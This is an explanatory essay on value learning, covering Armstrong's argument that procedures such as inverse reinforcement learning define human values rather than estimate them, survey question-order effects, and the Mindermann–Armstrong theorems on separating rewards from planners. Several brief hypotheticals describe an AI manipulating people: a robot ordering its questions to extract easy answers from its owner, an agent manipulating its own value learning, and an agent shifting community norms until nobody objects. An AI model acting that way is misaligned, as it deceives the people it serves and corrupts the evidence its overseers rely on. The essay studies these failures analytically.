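# How value-learning procedures fail when their output is taken as the definition of human values

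## What does it mean to treat a learning procedure as a definition of human values?

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from evidence such as what they do, what they say or how they rate things, instead of programmers writing it down by hand. LessWrong's reference page on value learning credits the idea to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Part of the appeal is that nobody has managed to write out in full what people care about, and a small mistake in a hand-written goal can lead a capable system to make large ones.

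A household robot's owner comes home at six and tells it to sort out the kitchen. There are dirty plates in the sink and groceries on the counter, so she could want it to tidy or to cook. Yesterday at this hour she cooked and left the plates. Dinner may matter more to her than a clean sink, or she may hate washing up and would love somebody else to do it. A value-learning system takes in evidence of this kind and returns an account of what she wants, which the robot then acts on.

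The account usually takes the form of a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for those that are more wanted. Suppose the robot has time for only one job. A dinner-first function might give a cooked meal 10 and a clean kitchen 4, while a cleaning-first function gives them 3 and 8. The robot also needs a *policy*, a rule that says what to do in each situation ("if there are groceries on the counter, cook; otherwise tidy"). *Regret* is how much worse a policy does than the best possible policy, measured by a given reward function. If V_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under reward function r, its regret is max V_r(π′) − V_r(π), where π′ ranges over all policies. If the robot tidies, its regret is 6 by the dinner-first function and 0 by the cleaning-first one, so regret can be calculated only after someone has chosen a reward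 function.

We write *P* for the procedure that turns evidence about people into a statement of what they want, and *R* for the true reward, the values a person is supposed to have independently of any procedure.

R and P usually appear together in current research. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) teach a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. They score each movement as a weighted sum of a handful of features, such as its distance from the laptop and how upright the mug stays. R is the person's "true preference weights", and P is the procedure the robot uses to find them. The robot watches demonstrations, forms a probability distribution over possible weights and works out which features the demonstrations covered badly. It then asks the person to choose the better movement in pairs that differ in those features, and each answer narrows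 the distribution. The researchers judge P by scoring its highest-ranked movements with the true weights.

### Armstrong's argument

In *Learning values, or defining them?* (2017), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, objected that authors tend to describe their procedure P as determining humans' underlying true reward R, when in most cases they have provided only P. The claim that people have true rewards is a further one and much harder to establish, because it requires showing that R exists and doesn't depend on how one chooses to define it.

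He explains the difference with two questions. The first is whether there is a teapot somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars. Nobody has searched closely enough to know, and perhaps nobody ever will, since a teapot that is there today could fall into the Sun before anyone completes a search. The question still seems to have a definite answer (almost certainly "no"), because someone could have sent a probe to any given spot and found out whether a teapot was there.

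The other question is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. Officially Argentina did, but Maradona scored its first goal with his hand, which is against the rules, and the referee let it stand. A probe wouldn't help settle whether Argentina *properly* won, because everyone already has the relevant facts. Even an all-knowing AI could only ask whether "win" means the referee's verdict or a result within the rules.

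In this essay, Armstrong argues about who has the burden of proof; he does not prove that human values belong with the football match. He thinks his point holds even if moral realists are right and there are facts about value that don't depend on anyone's opinion. There is still no satisfactory definition of R, and it is very hard to make a procedure converge on something nobody has defined. A year earlier, Sotala (2016) made much the same complaint in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, that researchers had proposed several ways to learn human values but none of the proposals satisfactorily defined them.

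Recent work still uses this framing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes two of the main families of methods, inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from behaviour) and preference learning, as attempts to recover a "latent" reward function, one that already exists but is hidden. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) also aims to infer latent human rewards. Some designs keep the machine unsure about R, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that this uncertainty is about which reward function a person has, not whether the person has one. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning, strictly speaking, returns a person's preferences over outcomes rather than the promised reward function, which is in the person's head and helped to produce those preferences.

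In Merker and colleagues' user study, the researchers gave the twelve participants four objectives (keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from the laptop, stay away from the person) rather than using the participants' own wishes about coffee. They then measured how well the robot recovered the matching reward. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), which tests a robot that learns from typed corrections, also gave each participant a preference fixed in advance, such as avoiding electronics while carrying coffee. This is sensible design because it keeps conditions the same across participants and gives the researchers something to score against, but it means that R exists in these studies because the researchers wrote it. The results are good evidence that P can recover a reward that somebody has already stated, but they can't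 show whether the owner in the kitchen at six o'clock has anything comparable for P to recover.

### What changes in practice

Armstrong considers the objection that there is no practical difference between having a true reward R with an imperfect estimator of it and having only the estimator. On this view, we might as well talk about R, because doing so is simpler.

Armstrong answers that treating P as an estimate or as a definition changes how researchers respond when they find a flaw. Suppose the robot's procedure concludes that the owner wants takeaway every night, because that is what she orders. A researcher who takes P for an estimate sees a measurement error and tries to make P converge better on R, perhaps with more data or a better model of how tired people choose. A researcher who takes P for a definition has to ask whether "what she orders at the end of a working day" is a good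 meaning for "what she wants", given that a robot is going to run her kitchen by it. Armstrong also thinks that believing in R makes people less likely to suspect that P might mislead them.

A case from language models shows how the same finding looks from both sides. Developers train many of these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers then train the first model to score well by those predictions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that this assumes people have preferences about the answers and that the rating task captures them. In the data they examined, leaving out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If ratings are an estimate, leaving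 those raters out is noise removal. If ratings are a definition, there are now two definitions of "harmful" that disagree on nearly one prompt in five, and someone has to say which of them a model should follow, and why. (Ghafouri and colleagues themselves keep the language of measurement. They want to separate genuine preferences from answers that people make up on the spot.)

Armstrong's evidence that the change of focus helps is his own experience. He writes that he found some of the problems with value-learning algorithms because he concentrated so hard on P and treated R as non-existent. He doesn't list the problems there, but a likely example is the one in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015), where an agent that is still learning its values can have a motive to manipulate the learning. This is one researcher's report, and a firm believer in R could presumably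 have found the same problem. Still, his explanation is plausible, because reading P as a rule makes it easier to see what P permits.

### A test for definitions

The essay ends with an example of the kind of question Armstrong wants people to ask. If we define victory by the official result, a referee can conceal rule-breaking and the cheat still counts as the winner. Is that acceptable for our purpose? It probably is for deciding who plays in the semi-final, but not for awarding a fair-play trophy.

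The same question gives a general test for value-learning procedures. Write the procedure out as a definition: "human values are whatever P returns". Suppose that a capable agent maximises that output. Then look for cases where the outcome meets the definition and people would reject it anyway. (How a definition can be wrong at all, if no R stands behind it, is a puzzle of its own.)

The agent's capability matters because definitions mostly fail in unusual cases. A weak system stays among ordinary cases, where a rough definition of what people want tends to match their actual reactions. A strong one searches widely for whatever scores highest, and the highest scores may come from cases that nobody considered when writing the definition.

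A simple definition, which seems respectful and spares the robot a lot of guessing, is that human values are what the owner says when asked. Under this definition, values would depend on how the questions are asked, because people's answers do. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* (2017), Armstrong cites a survey of Americans from around 1950 on whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. When that question came first, 36% agreed, compared with 73% when it followed a question about American journalists reporting from the Soviet Union. The Journalist's Resource, a site for reporters, describes a similar effect in a survey of 900 US adults in late 2014. In that survey, 86% agreed that it is sometimes acceptable for a parent to spank a child, but only 70% agreed among respondents who had first answered a question about a man hitting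 a woman.

If some answers are easier to satisfy than others, a robot that asks the questions itself and maximises its score will put them in whichever order produces the easy answers. The result meets the definition exactly, because the owner did say it, though she would be annoyed to learn how the robot got her to. The definition is therefore open to abuse, but it also fails with an honest robot, because two innocent orders can yield opposite answers and "what the owner says when asked" doesn't settle which one counts.

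One can repair this, for example by fixing the order of the questions or averaging over all orders, but each repair is a new definition that somebody has to choose. Armstrong compares asking for the "real" values of the people in the 1950 survey to asking whether Argentina really won. He also asks whether the way people behave when drunk reveals their true values, and answers, "do you want it to?" Deciding whether to count drunk wishes is a value judgment, which people will most likely make while sober. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Armstrong said he no longer wanted to align an AI to people's actual values, even idealised ones, but to have it construct values that are reasonable extensions of them.

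### Ambitious value learning

In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah (2018) presents ambitious value learning as one proposed solution to the specification problem, the problem of defining the behaviour we would want from an AI system. He explicitly separates defining this behaviour from computing it, so the definition can rely on hopelessly impractical means, including infinite computing power and any number of questions to a human. The proposal is to learn from human behaviour an explicit utility function (here, another name for a reward function) that captures what humans care about, and have the AI maximise it. Copying human behaviour is not enough, because the aim is to do better for people than they could do for themselves.

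Shah's assumptions are impractical. He allows the learner to place a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulated world, with fake memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. He acknowledges that these assumptions hide practical problems. A real system might act on its utility function before it has finished learning it, or meet situations so unlike its training data that the function no longer applies. So a good definition would not make an AI safe by itself. The idealisation is still useful because, with unlimited data and computing, a bad result can't be due to too little evidence and must come from a fault in the definition.

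Narrow value learning, by contrast, aims to produce the behaviour we want in some limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances (Shah, *What is narrow value learning?*). *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (Christiano, 2019) gives examples of both kinds. A narrow learner learns that its user is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious learner knows the user's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the user died tomorrow. The coffee-carrying robots are narrow learners, and talking about R does limited harm in their case, since a person who sees the mug pass too close to the laptop can object. Objecting becomes a less reliable safeguard as plans get longer and stranger. Christiano argues that narrow learning is more useful than it looks, but he concedes that it is unclear whether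 anything short of ambitious learning solves the problem in the long run, when machines can plan far better than we can. He also doubts that there is a unified "what I want" in many of the cases ambitious learning has to cover.

When data is assumed to be unlimited, discussion quickly turns to definitions, as it did under Shah's first post. One reader objected that a person with different life experiences ends up with different values, so experiments with fake memories would not yield one consistent utility function. The reader suggested first learning how people, as they are now, want their lives to go while they figure out their values, and then learning the full utility function only from lives of that kind. Shah replied that this assumes people can be mistaken in everything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most assumptions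 about error but could still be false. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but they might conceivably be better off if they let an AI argue with them about what they care about. More data would not have settled the disagreement, because it was about which human behaviour should count.

*The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (Christiano, 2018) considers a simplified case in which a researcher has unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The researcher must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano judged this problem wide open, even though nothing about the person's behaviour remains to be discovered. He wrote that progress in cognitive science might yield an answer, but he thought it much more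 likely that it would show the question "wasn't well defined".

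## If the procedure is the definition, how can it be wrong?

If the owner's values are by definition whatever she says when asked, the robot that put its questions in a convenient order wasn't wrong about her values. A procedure P that defines human values can't return the wrong ones, just as the metal bar that once defined the metre couldn't be the wrong length. Yet Armstrong's test is to look for bad results, and anyone who calls a result bad must be comparing it with some standard other than P. There are at least four candidates for that standard, and their supporters disagree about whether there is anything to discover.

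### Fitness for purpose

Armstrong's answer is that a definition can't be false, but it can be a bad one to use. Statisticians often face this problem. Kalton and Schuman's (1982) review of survey methods, *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, gives the example of counting the rooms in a home. The count depends on whether to include a landing or a kitchen used only for cooking, and whether a space divided by a curtain is one room or two. There is no true number of rooms that settles these choices, but a census office that wants to measure overcrowding has a good reason to leave out landings.

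A definition of human values is meant to give a capable agent something to maximise, and people judge whether it suits that purpose by looking at particular results. It needn't be perfect. *Literature Review*, Turchin and Denkenberger's survey of what AI safety researchers had written about human values up to early 2019, describes a later proposal of Armstrong's with three steps: identify a person's preferences, combine them into a utility function, and check that the function is not terribly wrong. The check would be pointless if the first two steps defined what the person values, but it makes sense if people hold some judgements about cases more firmly than they hold any definition.

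The obvious objection is that those judgements are values too. If a critic rejects P because it conflicts with some standard S, then S looks like the real definition and P like an attempt to approximate it. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, makes a general version of this argument about final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. Learning needs feedback in the form of some measure of error. A system that adjusts a goal to reduce an error is using that goal to meet a further standard, so that standard was its final goal all along. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI's goal is to realise whatever values Bostrom has described in an envelope. The AI may revise its guesses about the contents many times, but its goal never changes. On this argument, Armstrong's critic must also have a fixed standard that any revisions serve.

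One can reply that S is too incomplete to be a definition, because people can recognise some outcomes as terrible without having any rule that ranks the rest, and a robot needs that ranking. S isn't fixed either. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong describes how a lot of moral argument goes. One philosopher shows that an accepted principle, plus a plausible premise, implies something surprising. Another accepts the logic but finds the conclusion so wrong that they reject the principle or the premise. People revise principles to fit their judgements about cases, and sometimes do the reverse, so every principle and judgement is open to revision. This view avoids Petersen's argument by giving up on a final standard, but it means that two careful people may reach different conclusions. Armstrong accepts this, and he thinks even professional philosophers often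 owe their positions partly to chance.

### A true reward

Realists have a simpler account of error, on which people have a true reward R and P can get it wrong, as a thermometer can misread the temperature. Some realists take R to be moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, and others take it to be something in the brain. Turchin and Denkenberger call theories that place values in the brain "internalist" and contrast them with "behaviourist" theories, on which values appear only in what people do, such as choosing or approving. Behaviourist theories tend to merge the values with the method of extracting them, which creates a puzzle about error that internalists don't face.

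Armstrong objects in *Learning values, or defining them?* that nobody can make P converge on an undefined R. This objection isn't decisive by itself, because people could identify gold, and make mistakes about it, for thousands of years before anyone could define it by its atomic number. But they had samples of gold to argue over, and it is hard to say what would count as a sample of R. Behaviour alone isn't enough, because it doesn't determine the reward of someone whose rationality is unknown, as Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

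That leaves the brain, but people disagree about where in the brain to look for values. Sotala defines values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, roughly its estimate of how much reward to expect. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that reward can be located not only in explicit representations of value but also in the way a creature divides up the possibilities. For example, the owner in the kitchen may never consider throwing the dirty plates away. Luke Muehlhauser, whose work Turchin and Denkenberger summarise, counts three valuation systems in the human brain: one plans with a model of the world, one repeats what worked before and one resembles a reflex. He suggests basing an AI's goals on only the planning system.

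Excluding reflexes may well be a sensible choice, but no brain scan could show that they don't count. This doesn't refute the realist, but a realist who looks for R in the brain soon has to choose between definitions of it, and Armstrong wanted the discussion to start with that choice.

### Learning about one's own values

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, by Wentworth and Lorell, starts by noting that people seem to have beliefs about their own values and to revise those beliefs in light of evidence. It proposes that this evidence is the reward signals the brain receives, such as pleasure at a taste or squeamishness at a plan.

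To explain what this is evidence of, they imagine a television showing a computer-generated video of an unfamiliar object, which they call a squirgle. No squirgle exists, but a viewer can still discover a scratch on it that she had missed, or predict that a shiny spot will still be there later. The squirgle is "a thing" exactly to the extent that "many views of one object" compactly describes the images. Likewise, a person's values are a thing to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes her reward signals.

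On this account, P can be wrong about the owner's values in the same way that she might be wrong about them herself. Suppose she orders takeaway most nights and never much enjoys it, but is pleased with her dinner whenever she manages to cook. "She likes home cooking and hates the effort" then describes her reactions better than "she likes takeaway", so a procedure that returns takeaway is mistaken. Wentworth and Lorell can also distinguish new beliefs about values from new values. Someone who thinks he values power may find that he is too squeamish to step on other people to get it. If he would have been squeamish all along, he has learned something about his values. Ageing and having children, however, change his values because they alter the reward signals themselves.

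All this depends on reward signals being consistent enough for such a description to work. Wentworth and Lorell say that this is an empirical claim and that the sceptic is right if it is false, but they offer no measurements.

A reader of the essay raised a harder problem. Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to half the television screen going blue, where the viewer concludes that the set is broken, not that half the squirgle has turned into a blue square. But some people say they love the drug. The reader pointed out that a person could model the same experience as either "this is hacking my reward system" or "this is awesome." If both models fit the signals about equally well, the signals don't determine which one P should return.

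Another reader asked about a child who grows up among hard-working, puritanical peers and comes to feel good about dutiful work, when in a different family she would have got the same feeling from solving puzzles. Her values may be consistent, and P could be right or wrong about them, but they would still depend heavily on the people she happened to grow up around.

### The reporters

How consistent are people, then? Armstrong's main exhibit is the survey about press freedom, which has a longer history than he gives it. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, trace it to an experiment that Hyman and Sheatsley described in 1950 but which took place in 1948. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated it in 1980. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, gives counts from which one can work out the later percentages.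 (His table seems to have the headings for the two orders swapped, judging by his own text, and the figures below correct for that.)

| Year and order of questions | Would admit communist reporters to the US | Would have American reporters admitted to the USSR |
|---|---|---|
| 1948, communist reporters first | 36% | 66% |
| 1948, American reporters first | 73% | 90% |
| 1980, communist reporters first | 57% | 66% |
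| 1980, American reporters first | 76% | 83% |

The 1948 figures are Armstrong's; Stark and colleagues give 37% where he has 36%. They also make clear that different people were asked the questions in each order, so nobody changed their mind mid-interview. If the two groups were comparable, at least 36 people in every hundred would have answered the communist question differently had the order been reversed, though we can't tell which ones. By 1980 the gap between the two orders had shrunk to about 19 points.

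The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness. Someone who has just demanded access for American reporters feels awkward about shutting out communist ones, and someone who has just refused communist reporters feels awkward about demanding access for Americans. Stark and colleagues expect the effect only where people accept the norm, prefer one of the two groups, and don't think of the norm until the second question. Between 2013 and 2015 they tested a similar pair of questions, on whether businesses and labour unions may give money to political campaigns, and found the effect in the countries that met their conditions. In the United States, 43% would allow union contributions when that question came first, and 38% when it came second. In 1947, the same change of order lowered the figure from 23% to 16%.

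In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong concludes that the values of most people in the press-freedom survey were "underdetermined". A few presumably had firm views about press freedom or national security. The rest held weaker versions of both views, and the first question made one of them more prominent. He suspects that people's values change most easily on the issues they have thought about least.

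That is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Smith looked at how questions about alienation ("the rich get richer and the poor get poorer") affected people's confidence in big companies. Question order had the largest effect on people in the middle of the alienation scale, whose confidence differed by 23 points depending on the order. He guessed that many of them had no settled attitude, but when he looked for other signs of this, such as less education or more "don't knows", he mostly didn't find them.

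Large effects of question wording are compatible with a right answer that the questions measure badly. Kalton and Schuman describe a telephone survey that asked people about their family income. One version asked whether it was more than $5,000 and worked up, while another started at $25,000 and worked down. In one version 37.5% of people reported $15,000 or more, and in the other 63.7% did. The families had actual incomes however the question was worded.

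The difference is that someone could check the family's answer against its payslips. Kalton and Schuman explain that the true answer to a factual question can be found, at least in theory, from a source other than the person's own report, while the answer to an opinion question cannot. Researchers can show that two versions of an opinion question get different answers, but usually not which version is better. A realist can still say that one group of Americans in 1948 came closer to its true values than the other, but nobody has proposed an independent source that could be used to check this.

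Even-handedness seems to be a fairly stable value, but it requires only equal treatment. A country can satisfy it by admitting reporters from every other country or from none.

### Preferences made on the spot

Perhaps there were never any existing preferences for the questions to measure. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of human behaviour with no built-in reward or preference ordering. They model a person as something like a large language model already trained on a culture's language and products. This person acts by completing a pattern, in effect answering "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Tastes emerge from this process, shaped by experience, company and culture, whereas in theories of rational choice the modeller has to specify them at the start.

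The order effect is to be expected on a view like this. The previous question is part of the situation, and a respondent who has just talked about American reporters is in a situation about fairness. Both answers are normal completions, and she need not have a third answer that is independent of any situation. Another result from Kalton and Schuman fits this view well. When interviewers asked people what they would most prefer in a job, 59% of those shown a list picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, but only 21% of those who had to think of their own answer said anything comparable.

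Leibo and colleagues accept that people respond to incentives, but claim that pattern completion explains the same facts more simply than reward or utility does. The simplicity is debatable, because the explanation assumes that each person starts out with an entire culture in their head, and they admit that they have less to say about where culture first came from. Not all answers are constructed, either. Kalton and Schuman note that many studies looked for order effects on opinion questions and found none, and some desires, such as wanting a toothache to stop, depend little on who else is present.

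A procedure can still go wrong even if its output defines human values. For example, a robot might learn what its owner wants on a Monday when she is tired, then serve the same thing at her sister's wedding, where the pattern it learned doesn't apply. The view has more trouble explaining what is wrong with an agent that changes a community's norms until nobody objects to what it does. People today can condemn that by today's norms, but on this view there is no hidden quantity that the later community has got wrong.

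### The Euthyphro question

The classic version of this dispute is in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because the gods love it. Here, the question is whether the procedure returns something because people value it, or whether people count as valuing it because the procedure returns it.

For a realist, P returns things because people value them, when it is working, and it can fail as any detector can. Someone who treats P as a definition and adds nothing further has to say that people value things because P returns them. This view inherits an old difficulty with defining piety as what the gods love: if the gods had loved cruelty, cruelty would have been pious. Likewise, whatever the robot coaxed out of its owner would be what she values.

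Wentworth and Lorell answer differently for the robot and for the person whose values it is learning. The robot's procedure has to match a pattern that existed before the robot arrived, so it can be wrong in the way a detector can. For the person, something is a value because her reward signals add up to it, and no deeper fact about her values underlies those signals. For Leibo and colleagues, what is appropriate depends on what the local community approves of and punishes.

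Armstrong lets P define values but also lets people dismiss P. They adopt a definition for reasons, and can drop it when they see where it leads. One can ask Socrates' question again about the people: is a definition good because they accept it on reflection, or do they accept it because it is good? Armstrong leaves this open, and his practical advice doesn't depend on the answer. A realist checking whether P has missed R will also have to look at cases and ask whether people can accept the results. The four views disagree about cases where people have no settled reaction, or have two.

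### Why precision takes value judgements

Armstrong argues in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* that if human values are underdetermined, there will be several safe ways to make them precise, and somebody has to choose among them. Even knowing all the facts about people would not settle the choice. He uses drunken behaviour as his example.

A man has no wish to speak to his brother when sober, but always wants to ring him after four drinks. One could say that drink removes his inhibitions and shows what he really wants, or that it damages his judgement. A perfect record of his brain on both kinds of evening would explain how alcohol changes his behaviour, but a robot with access to his phone couldn't work out from that record alone which evening's wishes to follow. "Only sober wishes count" is a *normative assumption*, which means that it settles what counts as a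 want or a mistake and that observation alone cannot supply it. If the man makes this assumption while sober, his sober self is judging a dispute between itself and his drunk self.

A reader replied with a legend that the ancient Sumerians reconsidered their sober decisions when drunk and their drunken ones when sober, and acted only if both selves agreed. Herodotus tells much the same story about the Persians. This rule isn't neutral, because giving each self a veto favours leaving things as they are, which here means the brother never gets a call.

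The same thing happens without alcohol. Turchin and Denkenberger repeat Armstrong's example of a person who doesn't want to live past a hundred but who will, in every year of life, want to live until the next. These wishes conflict at ninety-nine. A utility function has to rank one above the other, and the person's behaviour up to that point is consistent with either ranking.

Another reader objected to forcing people into consistency, and thought an AI should instead work around their incoherence and present the world to them in ways they would approve of. The reply was that choosing how to do this means choosing among human values again. If people want to keep some of their vagueness, somebody has to specify which parts.

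Armstrong expects these choices to get harder as the world becomes less familiar. Hardly anybody today cares whether Richard the Lionheart and Philip of France neglected their feudal duties to each other, and nobody in the twelfth century had a view on medical malpractice law. People today have even less of a settled position on future disputes, many of which a powerful AI could cause.

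## What goes wrong if values are whatever best explains a person's behaviour?

Since people's answers depend on the order of the questions, a robot might do better to ignore what its owner says and watch what she does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works this way. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for actions that score well on a given reward function, while the inverse version starts from a person's actions and searches for a reward function that would explain them. If we take its output as the definition of her values, then her values are whichever reward function best explains her behaviour.

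To explain behaviour, the program needs an assumption about how people act on what they want. Assuming that they always pick the best action is too strict, because a single slip would rule out the person's actual values. Most methods instead assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that the probability that someone takes action a in situation s is proportional to exp(β·Q(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take that action and then act as well as possible, and β measures how reliably they choose. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best action.

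Suppose a woman wants to give up smoking but smokes after dinner on eight evenings out of ten. With β = 1 and only the evening's reward at stake, the ratio of the probability of smoking to that of abstaining is exp(r_smoke − r_abstain). Setting this equal to 8/2 gives smoking a higher reward by ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap is inversely proportional to β, so no positive β reverses it, and neither does another year of evidence if she keeps smoking at the same rate.

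Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use a similar smoker to warn that a model can predict a person's choices well and still miss what the person values. As an estimate, the 1.39 is biased, and a researcher would try to correct it with a better account of addiction. But if the 1.39 defines her values, then she wants to smoke, and the two evenings when she didn't were mistakes. An AI that maximised this reward would leave a packet of cigarettes beside her plate every night. She might well complain, and complaining is also behaviour, but value-learning procedures differ over how much weight to give what people say when it conflicts with what they do.

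### Any reward fits any behaviour

Boltzmann rationality treats errors as random, but real people's errors often follow a pattern. A program could therefore try to learn both what each person wants and how she goes wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) split a person into a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and bad habits. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her observed policy π if p(R) = π. To make inferring R as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows all of π and how her environment works, so watching her for longer can't add anything.

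Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Conversely, any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function.

Suppose a woman always chooses cake over fruit in the canteen. She may love cake, or she may much prefer fruit but have a decision process that makes her choose cake every time. Both explanations predict her choices perfectly.

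Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. An observer may also be unsure whether a person likes cake or just takes the nearest plate, but can find out by moving the plates. Moving the plates doesn't help when the planner, which maps her rewards to her behaviour, is unknown, because her policy π already specifies what she would do wherever the plates are.

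Mindermann and Armstrong then build three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy but which nobody would accept as an account of a person. To build them, they use a reward function R_π that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and an anti-greedy planner that takes the action with the lowest.

| Pair | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Why she takes the cake | What an AI maximising the reward would serve |
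|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | She would take it whatever the rewards were | Either; nothing matters to her |
| Greedy planner, R_π | 1 | 0 | It has the highest reward | Cake |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | −1 | 0 | It has the lowest reward | Fruit |

If we apply the greedy pair to her whole life instead of one lunch, it implies that she has never made a mistake, so an AI acting on it would keep her doing exactly what she does now. The anti-greedy pair implies that everything she does is a mistake. An AI acting on that would steer her away from all of it, including breathing and looking before she crosses the road.

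To show how much an agent could lose by maximising the wrong reward, Mindermann and Armstrong use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Let D be the largest regret that any policy can have under any of the possible reward functions. Whatever policy the agent follows, its regret is at least D/2 under at least one of those reward functions.

If the best and worst policies under a reward function R′ differ in score by D, an agent's regret under R′ can be as large as D. The negative, −R′, is also a possible reward function. The agent's regret under R′ is how far its score under R′ falls below the best score, and its regret under −R′ is how far that same score lies above the worst. These two distances add up to D, so they can't both be less than D/2.

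In the canteen, suppose the right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. A robot that always serves cake risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin reduces this to 1, and the bound shows that no policy does better in the worst case. The bound covers only the worst case, and most people would think it unlikely that the woman hates the cake she always takes. But her behaviour fits both possibilities equally well, so they can't have got that judgement from it.

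### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The story about the secret fruit-lover sounds contrived, and one might hope to rule it out by preferring simpler combinations of planner and reward. Scientists routinely do this with data, choosing a simple curve from the countless ones that pass through the same points.

Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy π by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code can then build any of the degenerate pairs from π. To get R_π, for example, the program returns 1 if an action matches π and 0 otherwise. Turning the simplest compatible pair into a degenerate one therefore adds at most a small fixed length c to the program, so the complexity of each degenerate pair is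 within c of the minimum.

The second result concerns reversed rewards. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with any reward R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R produces the same behaviour as p applied to R. Suppose an excellent account of the cake-eater includes her sweet tooth, her worries about her health and her habit of underestimating how ill she will feel afterwards. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner gives an account in which she hates everything she loves in the first. This second account predicts the same behaviour and is only about two minus signs longer.

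Both results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the right pair and every other pair takes pages to write, so that the simplest pair would be the right one. Mindermann and Armstrong call a language *c-reasonable* if the operations in their proofs never add more than c to the length of a pair. The two results are theorems for such a language. They argue, quite convincingly, that ordinary languages qualify for a small c, since the operations amount to a short loop, a comparison and a change of sign. But nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language.

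They also conjecture that the account of a person that we would accept is well above the minimum complexity, and they give three kinds of support for this. First, a good account has to contain a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so any particular account includes choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of inferring what people want from their behaviour, without finding one.

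These arguments show that a good account is complicated, but to support the conjecture they would have to show that it is more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour. That program can't be very short either, because a human brain produces the behaviour. If the brain really works by combining something like wants with something like planning, the shortest program might do so too. The same argument would also count against relying on simplicity in physics, because one can "explain" the history of the universe with laws that simply list everything that happens. Yet few physicists have given up on simplicity. The comparison is imperfect, because a physicist who only wants predictions can use any description that gives the right ones. A robot has to separate the wants from the planning and satisfy the wants as fully as it can, so it matters where the account divides them.

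Even if the conjecture is false, favouring simple explanations gives little protection against the reversed account. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a reversed account three bits longer than the right one is still an eighth as probable. That is uncomfortably high for an account in which the person wants the opposite of what we think.

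Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising running time as well as length would count against the greedy pair, because the program has to call the policy once for every action it compares. But it would not exclude the indifferent planner with zero reward, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but might still allow an unacceptable pair that treats the woman as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

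### Normative assumptions

Yet people work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. If a man throws his cigarettes in the bin, swears at himself and goes out at midnight to buy more, most of his neighbours would say he wants to quit and is failing. The theorems apply to the neighbours as much as to a computer. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simple explanations, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions are normative, like the rule that only sober wishes count. Mindermann and Armstrong connect the need for them to Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

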